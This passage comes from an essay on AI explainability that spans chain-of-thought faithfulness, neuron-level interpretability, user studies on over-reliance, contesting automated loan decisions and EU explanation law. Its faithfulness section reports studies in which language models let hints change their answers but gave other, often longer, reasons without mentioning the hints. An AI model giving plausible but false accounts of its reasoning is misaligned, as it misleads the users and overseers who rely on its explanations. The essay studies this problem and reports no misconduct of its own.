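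Her evidence is good for data in tables. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Lenders and courts mostly use this kind of data, so it seems reasonable to expect them to try a readable model first and to justify using any other kind. Many companies have a financial reason not to offer readable models, since it is hard to charge for each use of a model that consists of three rules.

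### Do a language model's reasons match what moved its answer?

Nobody can replace a language model with a points table, but the model can write out reasons for its answers. Many models now produce a chain of thought, a written sequence of steps before the final answer. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours reasons that sound convincing over reasons that accurately describe what the model did.

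Researchers usually test these reasons by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, or added a remark that suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cues, and instead gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

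Reasoning models do better but are far from reliable. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Later that year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 39 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent of the time. The unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is true.

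*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

| Study | Model | Cases in which the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek without reasoning training | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
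| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

The top score suggests that unfaithful reasons are not inevitable. Young found that a model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. But the two results for DeepSeek-R1 show that figures from different studies are not directly comparable. The studies used different cues and methods of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three such methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

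A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young took this as a sign that models suppress the information, though final answers are also much shorter, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

A lender could run a similar test on the chatbot that recommended refusing a loan and cited three missed payments. The lender could submit the same application with a different postcode. If the recommendation changed but neither explanation mentioned the postcode, the explanations would be unfaithful. If the recommendation stayed the same, the lender would have ruled out the postcode as an influence for that applicant only, and would know nothing about influences it had not tested.

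Another approach uses the stated reasons to compute the answer. Lyu and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate a question into computer code, which an ordinary program then ran. Much like MYCIN's rules, the code is a faithful account of how the program reached its answer, but it does not explain why the language model wrote that code. The approach works only for questions that can be expressed in symbols, such as sums and logic puzzles.

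Incomplete reasons can still be useful. Baker and colleagues have argued that a chain of thought can help developers spot dangerous behaviour even if it does not mirror the model's internal computation. A developer who reads thousands of chains of thought can benefit from catching only some of the problems, but a borrower who gets a single explanation needs it to be true.

### Reading the network itself

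Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network compute, so that people do not have to rely on the model's explanation of itself. The natural starting point is the neuron, the basic unit that adds up weighted inputs. Early results were discouraging because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

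Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixed concepts. Rudin's problem applies to these too, because the additional network might not work the way the original does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful concepts even in random networks. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the company's research in this field, lists a July 2025 study of how a related tool can be unfaithful to the mechanism it is supposed to describe.

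In 2026 several teams returned to studying individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a language model's behaviour could be traced to about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder concepts. In October Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. He estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, while about 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

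Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on the weakest response counted and on what someone considers "one thing". In a stricter test, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a description, another AI model was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random ones. This is better evidence than a description sounding right, because a wrong description would have failed the test.

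*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, supports part of the claim. It looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of only at what makes them fire. In about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron promoted the word "John" both for a question about password-cracking software, where it referred to the program John the Ripper, and for a question about the Gospels, where it referred to the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what made it fire, the neuron seems to respond to a random mixture of topics.

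Even if every neuron has a clear function, there may be too many to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 public models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per word or piece of a word, and the largest about 286,000. In Lipton's terms, the new findings may make language models more decomposable, since someone could say what each part does, but they do not make the models simulatable.

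*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found contrary evidence in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, where particular combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in another early image network to design problems that later networks do not have, and such problems might also explain the AlexNet result. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is also unknown whether the findings carry over to companies' unpublished models, which many people use every day.

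So far the practical uses are mainly for developers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model.

An investigator with access to a chatbot's weights could test whether a borrower's postcode affected its advice against his loan, though the reports on neurons do not include a tool that tells the borrower why it gave that advice. The investigator could look for neurons that respond to the postcode, switch them off and see whether the advice changed. A change would be good evidence that those neurons had mattered. The postcode might still have played a part if the advice stayed the same, because large networks often have several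 routes to the same answer and can use another when one is blocked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that descriptions of a model's internal state need this kind of check. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may be highly plausible, but only interfering with the model can show whether it is true.

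## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even an explanation that describes a model correctly may not help the person who receives it. A borrower may not understand it, a doctor may take it as a reason to follow bad advice, and a defendant may find nothing in it that he can use in court. Only testing explanations on people can show whether they help, and researchers rarely do this. In 2025 Ashley Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, and found that 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent, reported a study with human participants. Some of the other papers dealt with purely mathematical questions, and keyword searches miss some studies. But even if Suh's team missed nine in ten human studies, the share would be only 7 per cent.

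### Understanding a model and noticing its mistakes

DARPA's research programme was an exception, because it required its teams to run user studies. According to a 2021 retrospective by David Gunning and colleagues, about 12,700 people took part. They generally preferred systems that gave explanations to systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and complicated explanations could make performance worse because they took effort to interpret. Some teams found that explanations were most useful when the system was wrong. The teams used different tasks and measures, so their results do not yield a single estimate of how much explanations help.

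Experiments published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that understanding a system does not always help people manage it. Their 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. Every group received the same predictions, so any difference between groups came from how the model was presented.

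People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, so the formula would pass the interpretability test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than other participants did. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 107 experiments, links this result to information overload.

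This is evidence against Rudin's expectation that readable models make errors obvious. Her argument is strongest when the error is in the formula itself, as it was in the pneumonia model. A sensible formula can still misprice an unusual apartment, and studying the formula may distract people from what makes the apartment unusual.

### When people accept wrong advice

Researchers use the term over-reliance for following a system's advice when it is wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people work with a system that is about as accurate as they are. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. The system's advice made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice,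 whether it was right or wrong.

A small gain in accuracy can hide an increase in how often people accept wrong advice. Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, people accept 75 per cent of its right advice and 50 per cent of its wrong advice, so they make 70 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 85 per cent of its right advice and 80 per cent of its wrong advice, so they make 72 correct decisions.

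| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 70 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

An experiment that measured only accuracy would show a slight benefit from explanations, even though people caught six fewer of the system's errors. The benefit also depends on how accurate the system is. If it were right about only 60 of the 100 decisions and people behaved the same way, explanations would reduce the number of correct decisions from 65 to 59.

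Reinhard and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance on AI systems among both experts and laypeople. In other experiments they reviewed, people relied too heavily on systems that gave no explanations. But they cite work by Rader and colleagues in which explanations were less effective at helping people check whether the output was correct.

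These conflicts are hard to resolve because of what researchers chose to measure. Trust was among the most commonly measured outcomes in the 107 experiments. Only a small share measured how well people did the task, and researchers often overlooked whether people could detect errors. Many experiments also used mock-ups instead of working AI systems. This lets researchers control how often the advice is wrong, but people may behave differently with a real system whose mistakes affect them.

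### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. To compare different tasks, meta-analyses like this one express differences between groups in standard deviations, which measure how much individual results vary. For example, if people typically get 70 of 100 answers right with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.5 means five more right answers.

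People who had both AI advice and explanations did better than people who worked alone, with an effect of 0.52. But when Haag compared them with people who had AI advice without explanations, the effect was only 0.09, which in the example means about one more right answer in 100. Most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself.

Even this small estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. In the comparison with AI advice alone, the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, but leaving them out made the overall effect statistically insignificant too.

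In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, with an effect size of −0.23, and explanations made no significant difference to this result.

| Comparison | Source | Effect | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against people alone | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
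| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | Haag | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The kind of explanation made little difference either. Haag found effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The estimate for counterfactuals is especially uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.21. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, concludes that heat maps can improve people's performance but quite commonly have no effect or make it worse.

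A fair objection is that these studies measure only part of what explanations are for. Haag left out experiments in which people received explanations after a task to help them learn for the next one. A hospital might also save lives by using an explanation to discover the asthma problem before it installed the pneumonia model, but a study of how accurately doctors use a finished system would not measure that benefit. Still, the results count against the common assumption that adding an explanation to advice will lead to better decisions.

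Nearly all of this evidence also concerns people who use a system's advice. An applicant who has been refused a loan has a different problem, because he wants to know whether to accept a decision someone else has made.

### Trust in a decision that may be wrong

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. According to ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026), confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust, also measured on a seven-point scale, averaged 2.72 without an explanation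 and 3.60 with one.

Explanations also made people less inclined to appeal. Their average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation. The differences are large, but the case was imagined, and people who face prison or a large debt might be harder to reassure.

An explanation that persuades someone not to appeal saves them money and worry if their case was hopeless, but if the AI made a mistake, it leads them to accept a wrong ruling. A general account of how the AI works is especially unlikely to help people tell which situation they are in, since it would be the same whether the ruling was right or wrong.

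The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. This feeling accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect, but a polite explanation can make people feel respected even if it is false. Trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's quality unless researchers also check that trust rises when the system is right and falls when it is wrong.

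*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that people should be able to contest a ruling because doing so can correct errors and because it respects their dignity. Appeals can also benefit other people. Eric Loomis's appeal led the Wisconsin Supreme Court to limit how judges may use COMPAS scores, which it would not have done in his case if a courteous explanation of COMPAS had satisfied him.

### Changing yourself or challenging the decision

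A borrower who is refused a loan can seek recourse or contest the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that these depend on opposite assumptions. A borrower who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right to think he wouldn't repay, and tries to become someone who would, whereas one who contests the refusal maintains that he would have repaid the loan.

They define a wrong decision by the lender's own standards, because most disputes never reach a court and the borrower has to persuade the lender. A lender wants to approve people who will repay, so in the strongest sense a refusal is wrong if the borrower would have repaid. The lender can't know this in advance, so it adopts a rule, such as refusing anyone whose risk of default is above 40 per cent. In a weaker sense, a refusal is wrong if it breaks that rule. Suppose a model puts a borrower's risk at 55 per cent, but only 35 per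 cent of people with exactly his features default. The lender should have approved him under its own rule, even if he would have defaulted.

### An error somewhere near the applicant

Many writers have hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions by revealing something absurd in them. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a standard set of German credit records. A model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks, but would have approved him if he had asked for 38 marks more. People expect nearly identical applications to get the same decision, and don't expect asking for more money to improve an applicant's chances.

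If this expectation is right, the model must have made a mistake, but the counterfactual does not show whether the mistake was refusing 1,344 marks or approving 1,382. The applicant's refusal may therefore have been correct. The expectation can also be mistaken, since a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

The example shows what can happen, but not how often. It comes from a decision tree with no depth limit, and the applicant had the closest counterfactual of anyone the tree refused. The tree classified 68 per cent of applicants correctly. Approving everyone would have been correct for 70 per cent, so a sensible lender would not have used the tree.

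LIME gives even weaker grounds for a challenge. Suppose a lender approves people who have more than a 50 per cent chance of repaying. Among people with incomes close to an applicant's, the true chance rises with income from 31 to 49 per cent, but the model's estimate falls from 38 to 2 per cent. LIME would correctly show that the model counts a higher income against people in this range, which is absurd. But the model is still right to refuse them all, because their true chances are all below 50 per cent. This example reverses the figures in a counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues, in which the model rightly approves everyone.

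An anchor can conflict with what people consider a sufficient reason. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has a low bank balance and wants a loan for more than 31 months, but an experienced loan officer knows that people with large savings repay such loans. If the officer is right, the model wrongly refuses those people. An applicant without savings who receives this anchor has found an error that affects other people.

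If the applicant does have large savings and the officer's rule has no exceptions, however, he was wrongly refused, and the counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues does not cover this case. But he could show this from the officer's rule without ever seeing the anchor. Rules without exceptions are also rare in lending. Even a very high salary may not justify a loan to someone with heavy debts.

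These conflicts can still be a reason to investigate a decision, but they are not enough to overturn it. Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so a lender that reversed a refusal whenever someone found a mistake nearby would have to reverse nearly all its refusals.

### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. One comes from retraining the model. The result depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights. A lender could therefore train 100 models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about some applicants, as one would expect from Rudin's argument for readable models.

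Suppose 30 of the 100 models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse him. If approval is the right decision, 70 per cent of the models are wrong about him. If refusal is right, 30 per cent are wrong. Nobody needs to know which decision is right to conclude that at least 30 per cent of the models are wrong. In symbols:

P(wrong) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

Here P(approve) and P(refuse) are the chances that a model from this training process would approve or refuse him. The 100 models provide an estimate of both, so the estimated lower bound is the smaller of 0.30 and 0.70, or 30 per cent. This relies on several assumptions:

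- The lender's data about the applicant are correct.
- The lender's own model and the 100 others are independent random results of the same training process.
- The lender has no good reason to think that its model is better than the others.

The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. With 100 models, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. On average, a limited sample makes the lower bound look smaller than it is. The bound can never exceed 50 per cent, and it is zero if all the models agree. Models that agree can still all be wrong, since those that learned from the same records can share the same mistake.

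The 30 per cent is the share of models that would have approved him, not the chance that this particular refusal was wrong. If refusal is the right decision, those 30 models are wrong about him and the one that refused him was correct. To calculate the chance that his refusal was wrong, he would also need to know how likely it was that someone like him deserved approval. He can argue that the lender's way of producing a model gets his case wrong at least three times in ten, and that he might have got the loan if the lender had started from different random numbers.

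How much the models disagree matters too. If the threshold is 40 per cent and their estimates of his risk all fall between 38 and 43 per cent, he is a borderline applicant, and the lender has to set the threshold somewhere. But the estimates might range from 15 to 80 per cent, which suggests that the lender's records contain little information about people like him. The lender would then have good reason to ask him for more evidence before deciding.

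### Wrong data and overlooked facts

An error in the lender's records can be more decisive. In the earlier loan example, the network estimated the applicant's risk at 55 per cent, above the lender's threshold of 40. Suppose he can prove that he never missed a payment and that the lender confused him with someone of the same name. With the corrected record, the network estimates his risk at 25 per cent, so the lender should approve him by its own rule.

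This argument holds only if the network makes the right decision when it has the right data. That is a strong assumption, but the lender can hardly reject it without admitting that it does not trust its own model. If the lender does reject it, the applicant has more reason to ask what other equally good models would have decided.

Some errors make no difference to the decision. If the lender had instead recorded his time in the job incorrectly, correcting it would lower his risk only to 50 per cent, and he would still be refused. He therefore needs to see the data the lender used and run the model with corrected values. The Wisconsin court let Loomis check his answers for errors, but he could not find out whether correcting one would have changed his score.

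The remaining kind of evidence is relevant facts that the model never considered. A borrower who missed payments may have been in hospital at the time and have since returned to work. A student accused of cheating may have early drafts and handwritten notes. Such facts can show that a decision was wrong, even if it was reasonable given the original data.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that if a lender predicts as well as its data allow, considering more features will not increase its average number of wrong decisions. The theorem holds if the lender refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 50 per cent, but it can fail for other thresholds. Suppose 38 of 100 similar applicants would default. A lender with a 40 per cent threshold approves them all and makes 38 mistakes. It then learns a fact that divides them into two groups of 50, with 21 people who would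 default in the first (42 per cent) and 17 in the second (34 per cent). The lender now refuses the first group, including 29 people who would have repaid, and approves the second, including the 17 who would default, for a total of 46 mistakes.

Their conclusion still holds if the mistakes are weighted by how much the lender minds them. A lender that sets its threshold at 40 per cent treats a bad loan as 1.5 times as serious as refusing someone who would have repaid. With that weighting, the new fact reduces the weighted total of mistakes from 57 to 54.5. So more evidence serves the lender's aims on average, even though it could lead to more mistaken refusals.

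New facts are hard for the lender to weigh because it has no model that includes them. The borrower has to argue that his stay in hospital makes him a better risk than the score suggests, and the lender has to judge how much difference it makes. Some mistakes will remain, since a borrower cannot prove that he will repay if that depends on events no one can foresee.

All three kinds of evidence would burden lenders, who would have to train extra models, answer applicants' queries and read their submissions. Enough queries could also expose a formula that lenders want to keep secret. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that perhaps a lender that cannot support challenges should not automate the decision. They also argue that European data protection law may already give people a right to this evidence.

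### Letting applicants question the model

Three months later, Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reached a similar view of counterfactuals with a different argument. They define contestability as giving someone enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, and distinguish it from justification, which concerns whether an organisation should use a model at all. Experts can assess a model's overall reliability on the public's behalf, but a person contesting a decision has to find the error in their own case.

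Huang and Grote chose counterfactuals because they seem to avoid some common objections to explanations, such as their cost. Even so, they conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

The loan example shows why. The lender might tell the applicant that he would have got the loan if he had not missed a payment. The applicant then learns that his record contains a missed payment and can object that the record is wrong. But the lender could just as truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan with a higher income. If he receives only that explanation, he may look for a better-paid job and never discover the error.

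Their remedy is to let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. This is close to what Freiesleben and colleagues recommend for checking data, and it would let the applicant ask about whatever he suspects is wrong. The limit matters to the lender because, in the three-feature example, seven queries would be enough to reconstruct the network's entire table of risks. Queries work best if the applicant can see his record first, since otherwise he has to guess which entry might be false.

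Neither queries nor the three kinds of evidence would settle every dispute. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections to a lender's standards, such as the complaint that it uses a feature it should not. An ordinary counterfactual can be enough for these objections. If it shows the 55-year-old applicant that his age changed the decision, it supports his complaint even if the bank judged his risk perfectly.

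## Can a person demand an explanation by law?

In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a computer makes alone. Lawyers argued for years over whether this right existed, and the EU's highest court confirmed it only in 2025. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Newer laws, including those in California and South Korea, differ in which decisions they cover and how much a company has to reveal.

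### A right that appeared only in the preamble

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

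Article 15 entitles people to access their data and, where Article 22 applies, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which says safeguards should include the right to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

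Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought a lender should at least be able to say how features relate to predictions, such as which features matter most and whether belonging to a minority makes a refusal more likely.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied that the regulation gives people this right. They pointed out that Article 22 leaves explanation out of its list of safeguards. The European Parliament had wanted it in the article, but the final text mentions it only in the recital, so the omission looked deliberate. Companies must also provide the same "meaningful information" when they collect someone's data, before there is any decision to explain, so Wachter and her co-authors inferred that the phrase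 covers only how a system works in general. On this reading, a lender could send every applicant the same description of its model without telling any of them why it had refused a loan.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, particularly to contest a decision. A general description of a model would rarely be enough for that.

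### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who owes an explanation when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, the German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions.

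If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but had made no decision, and the lender that made the decision would not normally know how the score was produced. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision. It held that an agency makes an automated decision if the company that receives its score "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA's score met this test because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is low.

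SCHUFA therefore owed OQ information about the logic of her score. The ruling also affected its business beyond her case, because the CJEU read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. An agency that produces such scores has to show that an exception covers it. The German court doubted that German law provided one, since the statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

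The phrase "draws strongly" leaves room for argument. A lender whose staff also read bank statements and references could say that the score was only one of several factors. Under European guidelines, an employee who merely approves whatever the computer recommends does not count as human involvement, but it can be hard for an applicant to prove that this happened. The ruling would not have helped Eric Loomis, because the GDPR does not cover criminal sentencing.

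### The phone contract that cost ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The agency told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information did not allow her to understand the score. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough.

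When CK went back to court, the judges noticed that the information the agency had sent her suggested her credit was very good, although its actual assessment had lost her the contract. The explanation was probably unfaithful as well as vague, which is a more serious problem.

A court-appointed expert said that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which people receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert said, the agency should also list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Viennese court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

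The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. As Selbst and Powles had, the court reasoned from the purpose of the information, which is to let people contest a decision effectively. They cannot do that without knowing the reasons for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that the recital is not binding, but the court used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

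The CJEU requires companies to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the CJEU's standard, because most people could not understand either. A lender therefore cannot comply by sending an applicant all the weights of its neural network. It also cannot refuse to explain because the network is too complicated, since the CJEU held that complexity does not remove the duty.

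The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the Viennese court confirms that CK's real assessment differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference, and a plausible account of equal weights would not be enough.

The CJEU also suggested that the Viennese court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. It fits poorly with the CJEU's reasoning that the right exists so that people can contest decisions, because a single counterfactual may leave out the factor they would want to challenge. The Viennese judges could avoid this problem by requiring several variations. Another part of Article 15 gives CK access to the data themselves, so she can also check them for errors.

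The ruling makes some earlier national judgments hard to defend. In a decision Górski describes, an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights its system used across all cases. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. CK could learn from these weights which factors usually matter, but not why she was refused. Other courts held that people are not entitled to enough information to recalculate their scores. That position still seems defensible, because the CJEU did not require disclosure of the formula.

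### How courts weigh trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK any more. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that a member state may not decide the matter in advance with a general rule, and that the interests must be weighed in each case.

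A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure to the applicant, but secrecy should not leave the applicant with nothing.

The Wisconsin justices upheld Loomis's sentence without knowing how COMPAS weighted his answers. Under the CJEU's procedure, the judges would have seen the formula even if Loomis never did. A weakness of the procedure is that CK cannot check whether an explanation is true without the formula, so she depends on an official with the time and skill to compare the two.

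### Two newer rights in Europe

The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act each add a right to an explanation. Both rights apply even when the decision was not fully automated.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a high-risk AI system, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
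| Who explains | Whoever makes the decision, including an agency whose score is decisive | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| Start date | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 December 2027 in practice, though the text is unclear |

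Suppose a model puts a loan applicant's risk at 55 per cent, and a loan officer sees the score, reads the applicant's bank statements and refuses the loan. Under the GDPR, the applicant is entitled to an explanation only if the score was decisive. The directive requires only that the assessment involved automated processing, and it also lets him ask for a person to review the assessment. The directive covers a points table in a spreadsheet as well as a neural network. Because EU directives take effect through national laws, his exact rights depend on where he lives.

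Credit scoring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to it. The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the directive provides it. The argument is convincing for an ordinary consumer loan, though the words "to the extent" could let a court use Article 86 to fill gaps. For example, the directive does not cover mortgages, so someone refused a mortgage may still need Article 86.

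### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

The EU has been revising its technology laws through two packages, both called the Digital Omnibus. The package on AI has already become law. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

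It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed with them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections, so until December 2027 a company could argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk.

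The package that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The European Commission's original draft, from November 2025, would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would also let them refuse data requests that they consider an abuse of the right of access.

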